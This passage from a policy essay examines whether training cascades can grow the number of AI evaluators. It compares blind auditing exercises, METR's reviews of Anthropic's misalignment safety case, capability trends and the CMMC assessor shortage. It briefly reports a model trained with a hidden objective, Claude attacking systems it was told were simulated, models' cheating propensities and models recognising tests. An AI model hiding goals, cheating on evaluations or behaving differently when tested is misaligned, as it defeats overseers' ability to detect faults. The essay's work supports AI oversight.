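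The break-ins raise the same difficulty in reverse. Claude's instructions said that the systems were simulated, and it might have attacked them only because it believed this, or it might have done so anyway.

Counsellors face a mild version of this problem, since clients sometimes say what they think the counsellor wants to hear. Fraud investigators might be a closer comparison, because the people they investigate have reason to appear innocent. The health and education cascades didn't train anyone for that kind of work, so they provide little evidence on whether the habit of questioning good results can be passed down through several tiers of teaching.

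### What people find in blind exercises

In a blind exercise, researchers hide a fault in a model and see whether other people can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a particular goal and gave the model to four teams without telling them what the goal was. Three teams, which could examine the model's internals and training data, found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and didn't find it.

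The exercise shows that skilled people with good access can find a model's hidden goal, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of skill from that of access. It also used only one model, which did have a hidden goal, so it couldn't show how often the teams would have reported one in a model that had none.

In later exercises that included harmless cases, the auditors whom Shenoy and colleagues tested struggled, while Sam Bowman of Anthropic classified every model correctly. The tasks differed too much to tell whether Bowman's experience explains his better results.

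Research on cascades still needs to compare people's performance before and after a course. An institute could test trainees on one set of models with planted faults on the first day and a similar set on the last. If experts took the same tests, the results would also show how far the trainees remained below expert level.

There is less evidence comparing expert and lay red-teamers. Which group does better may depend on which failures count, since ordinary users may find some that experts miss. A gap between the groups could also come from their tools, because AI help made a large difference to Park and colleagues' red-teamers.

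A fair comparison of experts and ordinary users would give both groups the same model, tools and hours, without telling the judges who made each attack. It would count distinct weaknesses, because a hundred versions of one attack help a developer little more than one does. If ordinary users did nearly as well as experts on most kinds of failure, an institute could recruit widely and would need a cascade only for the remaining kinds.

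### Judging a company's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August report makes one about misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. The case rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

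Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

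The reviewers had to work out which parts of the argument the conclusion depended on. This matters because a conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities will stop holding as models improve.

The review was fairly brief, and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A trainee who practised only on published reports wouldn't have seen those examples.

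Some of this work is easier to teach. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also criticised the survey's small sample and the lack of detail in its questions. A course in survey methods could cover all three problems.

But METR's overall verdict on that report took more judgement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, even though it found the company's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR also had results from its own tests, which had suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

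Reviewers also draw on experience from outside the case they are reviewing. METR (2026) said in a March review that its earlier tests of Claude models had informed its "impressions of capabilities and cheating propensities". A trainer can't put such impressions in a manual, although newcomers could form their own by spending time with the same models.

Even experts who see confidential evidence can remain unsure what it means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

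A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An examiner who used a case like this would have to mark the trainee's reasoning, because experts don't know the right answer.

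In most cases, later events won't show whether a reviewer was right either. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 5%. 19 times out of 20, there would be no catastrophe and the reviewer would seem to have been right. Someone with poor judgement could build up a clean record this way and then be an obvious choice to train others.

Trainees also have few examples to learn from. METR has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, including *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A trainee could read all of them in a few days, and they show only how one organisation reviews one company.

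### An 18-month course in a fast-moving field

Therapists who finished Norway's 18-month parenting course in 2017 probably met much the same family problems as those who finished in 2001. The field of AI evaluation, by contrast, would change a great deal during a course of that length.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Their tasks are mostly in software. At that rate, the time horizon would double five times during an 18-month training program, so if it were one hour when trainees started, it would be 32 hours when they graduated.

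The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data under different assumptions in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A doubling time 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months would mean 23-fold or 47-fold growth over 18 months. The trend could also speed up or slow down.

A cascade makes the problem worse. If tier 1 finishes the course before tier 2 begins, tier 2 will graduate three years after the experts wrote the first lesson. At the current rate, three years is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. This isn't a forecast, but it shows why the experts would have to keep revising the course for every tier.

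Particular tests go out of date first. METR (2026) reported in February that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less, and that it had to build new ones. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in March that the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks. An evaluator could have run that test flawlessly and still been unable to tell one strong model from another.

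Experts' expectations can change as quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March Cotra thought this was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The January forecast may therefore have been better than it looked in March, though the change of tasks makes it hard to be sure. A trainee who had memorised either expectation would have needed to revise it within months.

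The usual reply is that methods of inquiry go out of date more slowly than particular tests. An evaluator will probably still need to read an agent's log before trusting its score, and to suspect a broken task when every result is zero. A statistician decades ago would have understood METR's criticisms of Anthropic's survey.

In their plans for audits, Brundage and colleagues similarly expect a company's governance and safety culture to change slowly enough for periodic reviews, while a model's behaviour and software settings need continuous automated monitoring. They warn that parts of an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. By the same reasoning, a course on how to examine a company's governance should stay useful longer than one on the behaviour of a particular model.

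The reply is convincing for much of an evaluator's training, but some methods also become outdated, such as searching a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. Good habits also depend on current knowledge, because a careful reader who doesn't know what the latest agents can do may not recognise an unusual shortcut as cheating.

An institute could teach the lasting methods first and leave specific tests until the final weeks. Graduates would then need frequent updates. If evenly spaced, Norway's long-term minimum of three coaching days a year would leave four months between sessions, long enough for time horizons to more than double.

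### Which parts of the work a cascade could carry

The ranking below is an inference from the features of each job and from results in other fields, not from tests of AI evaluators.

| Part of the work | How much a manual can cover | When a mistake shows | What ages fastest | Suited to a cascade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a standard test | Most of it | At once on practice logs, but perhaps months later in real work | The test itself | Yes |
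| Open-ended red-teaming | Some of it | Perhaps only when someone else finds the weakness | Known attacks | Yes, with long coaching |
| Designing a test | Little of it | When others use the test or reanalyse its results | The difficulty of the tasks | Poorly, but few people need the skill |
| Judging a safety case | Little of it | Perhaps never | The evidence about current models | Poorly |

Running a standard test most resembles newborn resuscitation. A trainer can demonstrate the steps, and an examiner can check them on prepared logs. The results from India and Kenya suggest that most people would pass at first but that some would lose the skill without practice. People in lower tiers would also need somewhere to send odd results, including any sign that a model had recognised the test.

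Red-teaming is more like motivational interviewing. The caseworkers' results suggest that a six-day course would produce people who work through the list of known attacks but miss a promising answer from the model. The Norwegian therapists' results are more encouraging, but they suggest that red-teamers would need many months of coached practice.

Designing a test takes judgement that seems hard to learn from examples alone. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had presumably learned from many published evaluations, so examples weren't enough for them, but this is only weak evidence about human trainees.

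A test's users can also find it hard to notice the choices its designer made. METR's original method based the length of each task on people's successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler also accounted for failed attempts, models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Someone could run the test correctly for years without questioning that choice. One good test can serve hundreds of evaluators, so the field could train test designers in small groups beside experts, without needing a cascade.

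Reviewing safety cases is the hardest part of AI evaluation to pass on. Trainees could learn to catch miscounted answers and unsupported claims, and an institute could test this by planting such flaws in old reports. To learn the rest of the skill, they would probably have to review real cases alongside experienced reviewers and compare their reasoning before leading a review, let alone teaching.

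The Norwegian result is the best argument against putting safety cases last, since therapists also rely on judgement and their scores held up. But the people scoring them could watch a session and largely agree on how good it was. If experienced reviewers separately assessed the same safety cases and reached similar verdicts for similar reasons, trainers would have a standard to teach, and a cascade for safety case review would be much more promising.

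## How fast the number of AI evaluators could grow

Where a cascade suits the work, it could multiply the number of AI evaluators within a few years, but skill can be lost at each extra tier. A simple model shows how much the result depends on the share of skill retained at each step.

### A model of growth and loss

The model has seven inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | Number of experts at the start |
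| r | Trainees per trainer in each cycle |
| T | Length of a cycle in years, from the start of one class to the start of the next |
| q | Share of trainees who qualify |
| p | Share of working evaluators who train others in a given cycle |
| d | Share of evaluators who leave the work each year |
| α | Share of a trainer's skill that the trainees end up with |

After n cycles, the number of people doing the work is:

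N = E × [(1 − d)ᵀ + p × r × q]ⁿ

The first term in the brackets is the share of evaluators who stay for the whole cycle, and the second is the number of newcomers per evaluator. If they add up to 1.3, the workforce grows by 30% each cycle.

The formula for headcount doesn't include α, so a programme can grow on schedule even if each new tier of graduates is less skilled than the last. After n cycles, people in the lowest tier have αⁿ of the experts' skill, as in Sadki's formula.

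The average across the whole workforce is higher, because some of the experts and early trainees are still working and still teaching. If trainers come in equal proportions from every tier, the average is:

{[(1 − d)ᵀ + α × p × r × q] ÷ [(1 − d)ᵀ + p × r × q]}ⁿ

A single percentage is a crude measure of skill, because an evaluator with 70% of an expert's skill might find 70% of all faults, or every easy fault and none of the hard ones.

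### What a pass mark costs

A pass mark can stop the loss of skill from building up, but fewer people qualify. Suppose ten experts teach five people each, everyone who qualifies teaches another five, and nobody leaves. Each class averages 90% of its trainers' skill, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table compares a cascade that passes everyone with one that passes only people who reach 85% of the experts' skill.

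| Tier | Graduates, everyone passes | Average skill | Graduates, pass mark of 85% | Average skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 90% | 35 | 95% |
| 2 | 250 | 81% | 90 | 93% |
| 3 | 1,250 | 73% | 206 | 93% |

With the pass mark, tier 3 has about a sixth as many people, but they are nearly as good as those in tier 1 because only the better trainees go on to teach. The share who pass still falls from 69% in tier 1 to 46% in tier 3, so a planner who recorded failures would see the teaching getting worse.

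The example favors exams by assuming that the test measures skill perfectly. It is also strict in allowing trainees only one attempt. Norway's family therapists could try again after extra coaching, so the standard there mostly took up coaches' time instead of reducing the number of graduates.

Organisations that sell training may prefer to lower the standard. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warned in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that competition between providers of AI auditor certificates could reduce the quality of training as they tried to be cheaper and faster. They wanted policymakers to set minimum requirements.

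### How fast Norway grew

Norway had certified 34 therapists by 2001 and 113 by 2003, growth of 82% a year. Average scores dipped in this second generation of therapists. The growth rates below are calculated from Askeland and colleagues' published figures and count everyone who ever qualified.

| Generation | Total qualified, before and after | Growth per year | New generation's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
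| 2 (2003) | 34 → 113 | 82% | 6.34 |
| 3 (2006) | 113 → 182 | 17% | 6.95 |
| 4 (2009) | 182 → 293 | 17% | 6.89 |
| 5 (2011) | 293 → 366 | 12% | 6.80 |
| 6 (2015) | 366 → 456 | 6% | 6.93 |
| 7 (2017) | 456 → 491 | 4% | 7.03 |

Either fast growth or inexperience could have caused the dip, because Norway's trainers and scorers were also new at the time. These two causes will be hard to separate in most new cascades, which grow fastest in percentage terms at the start, when their trainers are least experienced. After 2003, growth slowed from 17% to 4% a year while scores hardly changed.

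By the end of the study, 314 therapists were still active. Growth from 34 to 314 in 16 years averages about 15% a year.

The same figures give rough values for two of the model's inputs. A departure rate of about 5% a year would leave 314 of the 491 people who qualified still active. The programme's roughly 80 trainers and coaches make up about a quarter of the active therapists, so p is about 25%.

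Norway could probably have trained therapists faster. It added between 18 and 40 every year, and its latest class had 35 people, fewer than half the number of trainers and coaches. These trainers also had to coach people who had already qualified, which the model doesn't include.

### The US defence department's assessors

The US government needed assessors to check defence contractors' cybersecurity much faster than Norway needed therapists. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes the assessment programme, called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The defence department planned to make many contractors pass an outside assessment every three years, covering 110 security requirements that protect sensitive but unclassified information.

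The training works much like a cascade. Instructors who hold the certificates themselves teach newcomers, who first become "certified professionals". Certified professionals can join assessments, but a certified assessor makes all the final decisions. Professionals can later qualify as assessors. To lead an assessment, a person also needs at least five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, and faster courses can't shorten those years.

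In December 2025, the programme had 633 certified assessors, of whom 290 were qualified to lead assessments. The later figures below come from The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits the assessment firms.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 | Growth in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised assessment organisations | 92 | Over 110 | 20% |
| Certified assessors | 633 | Over 1,100 | 74% |
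| Certified professionals | 1,339 | Over 2,000 | 49% |

The number of assessors grew at a rate that would multiply it by about 2.3 in a year. Part of this growth may have come from clearing a backlog, since more than a thousand professionals had already taken the first step. The number of organisations grew more slowly, perhaps because a government team has to assess each one's security before it can start. In December, 14 organisations were waiting for that assessment and another 14 had passed it but were not yet authorised.

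GAO warned in March 2026 that the US Department of Defense had no documented plan for a shortage of cybersecurity assessors. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* put the number of contractors that needed certification at about 80,000, and defence officials later put it above 100,000.

The department suspended the requirement on 13 July, four months before outside assessments were due to become a condition of winning many contracts. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "the math just simply doesn't math", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. The article compares the 100,000 companies with about 100 assessors, but that was the number of organisations, and there were probably around ten times as many individual assessors.

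Even so, there were too few assessors. Assessing 100,000 companies every three years means about 33,000 assessments a year. If each took two people, the 1,100 assessors would each have to work on about 60 a year, or more than one a week. About 2,000 contractors had obtained a certificate since early 2025.

The Cyber AB says the programme was on course to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, which is plausible. If each assessor could manage 20 assessments a year, the programme would need about 3,300 assessors, and at the recent rate of growth it would have them in about 16 months. But that rate might not have lasted, and the Cyber AB has an interest in the programme's survival.

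The defence department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the suspension to both the shortage and the cost to small businesses. Some of that cost had little to do with assessors. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells cybersecurity services, says contractors who responded to the department's review often mentioned software licences and paperwork.

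For now, contractors mostly assess themselves, and the government does some assessments, as the Department of War's *About CMMC* explains. The Cyber AB admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than its later outside assessment. In late October, a task force outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems reports that these included clearer guidance for assessors and a possible narrower restart, but nobody had approved either.

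If a law required thousands of AI audits before there were enough auditors, legislators might likewise drop the requirement instead of waiting. People are also less likely to pay for auditor training if the demand for auditors could disappear. The Cyber AB warns that its assessors and training firms would not survive another long break.

The headcounts don't measure how well the assessors work. In an audit, the Department of Defense's inspector general (DoD OIG) recommended checking that the person in charge of quality at each assessment organisation was certified and on the staff. Eight of the audit's nine recommendations are still listed as open. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of assessors' skills with those of their instructors.

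Officials told GAO that updating the courses and exams could also take up to a year after new rules become final. At the current rate, AI time horizons would double about three times in a year.

### Two scenarios for AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have published a count of people who can evaluate advanced AI systems to an expert standard, so both scenarios below start with a guess of 100. Doubling that number would double every headcount that follows.

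In the slow scenario, each trainer coaches two people through real evaluations for 18 months, and trainees must pass a practical test. In the fast scenario, each trainer teaches six people a year, almost everyone gets a certificate, and nobody checks the work of the lower tiers.

| Input | Slow, supervised | Fast, unsupervised | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting experts (E) | 100 | 100 | Guess |
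| Trainees per trainer (r) | 2 | 6 | Guesses; 6 makes growth match that of the US defence assessors |
| Length of a cycle (T) | 1.5 years | 1 year | Norway's course; guess |
| Share who qualify (q) | 90% | 95% | Guesses, close to Norway's 94% |
| Share who train (p) | 25% | 25% | Rough figure from Norway |
| Yearly departures (d) | 10% | 10% | Guess, twice Norway's rate |
| Skill kept per tier (α) | 98% | 70% to 90% | Guesses |

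The 98% guess about skill is easier to defend than the other, because the randomised trials of well-supported in-house trainers found little or no loss of skill over one step. There is no good evidence for any particular figure for training without supervision.

After three years, the model gives the following results, rounded to the nearest ten.

| | Slow, supervised | Fast, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
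| Original experts still working | 70 | 70 |
| Tier 1 | 80 | 350 |
| Tier 2 | 20 | 550 |
| Tier 3 | 0 | 290 |
| Total | 170 | 1,260 |

The slow workforce grows by 19% a year, a little faster than Norway's. It would take about 14 years to reach the size the fast workforce reaches in three.

Suppose an evaluator needs at least 80% of an expert's skill to work without supervision. All 170 people in the slow scenario meet that standard. In the fast scenario, the number depends almost entirely on α:

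- If each tier keeps 90%, about 970 people meet the standard, and only tier 3 falls short.
- If each tier keeps 80%, about 420 do.
- If each tier keeps 70%, only the 70 remaining experts do, and nearly 1,200 people hold certificates for work they can't do properly.

People within a tier differ, so the actual drop would be less sudden. But the fast cascade could still produce more than five times as many competent evaluators as the slow one, or fewer than half as many, and its headcount would be the same in both cases.

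Multiplying headcount by average skill would hide this. Even if each tier kept only 70%, the fast workforce would average 54% of an expert's skill, so its 1,260 people would count as about 680 experts. That calculation makes sense for work such as running more copies of a simple test, but it is misleading for audits, because adding auditors doesn't help if they would all miss the same sabotaged result.

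A practical exam for the first class would settle much of the uncertainty before tier 2 began. The 25 trainers in the fast scenario would have 150 trainees. With the same 10-point spread as before, about 126 of them would reach the 80% standard if α were 90%, but only about 24 if α were 70%. An institute could therefore start with the fast course and switch to coaching if too many trainees failed. Switching would set it back a year but keep unready people from teaching the next class.

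Departures reduce the total by a larger share in the slow scenario, because replacing people takes longer. If 20% left each year instead of 10%, the slow total after three years would fall from 170 to about 140, and the fast total from 1,260 to about 1,100. Both totals include any evaluators who stay in the job but lose the skill, as some newborn-care staff did.

None of the announced plans exactly matches either scenario, because none includes a target number of evaluators or a chain of trainers. Brundage and colleagues' proposal that newcomers learn on joint audits is closest to the slow scenario. The UK's possible certification scheme could resemble either, depending on how long the courses are and how hard the test is. The White House accord creates demand for evaluators but doesn't provide any training. If audit firms responded by having each year's recruits teach the next, they would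 be close to the fast scenario.

The slow scenario might not keep up with demand. The UK government's market forecast implies growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, 100 evaluators would become 220 after three years, compared with 170 in the slow scenario. Coaching three trainees at a time instead of two would raise growth to about 33% a year, if the trainers could do so without lowering the standard.
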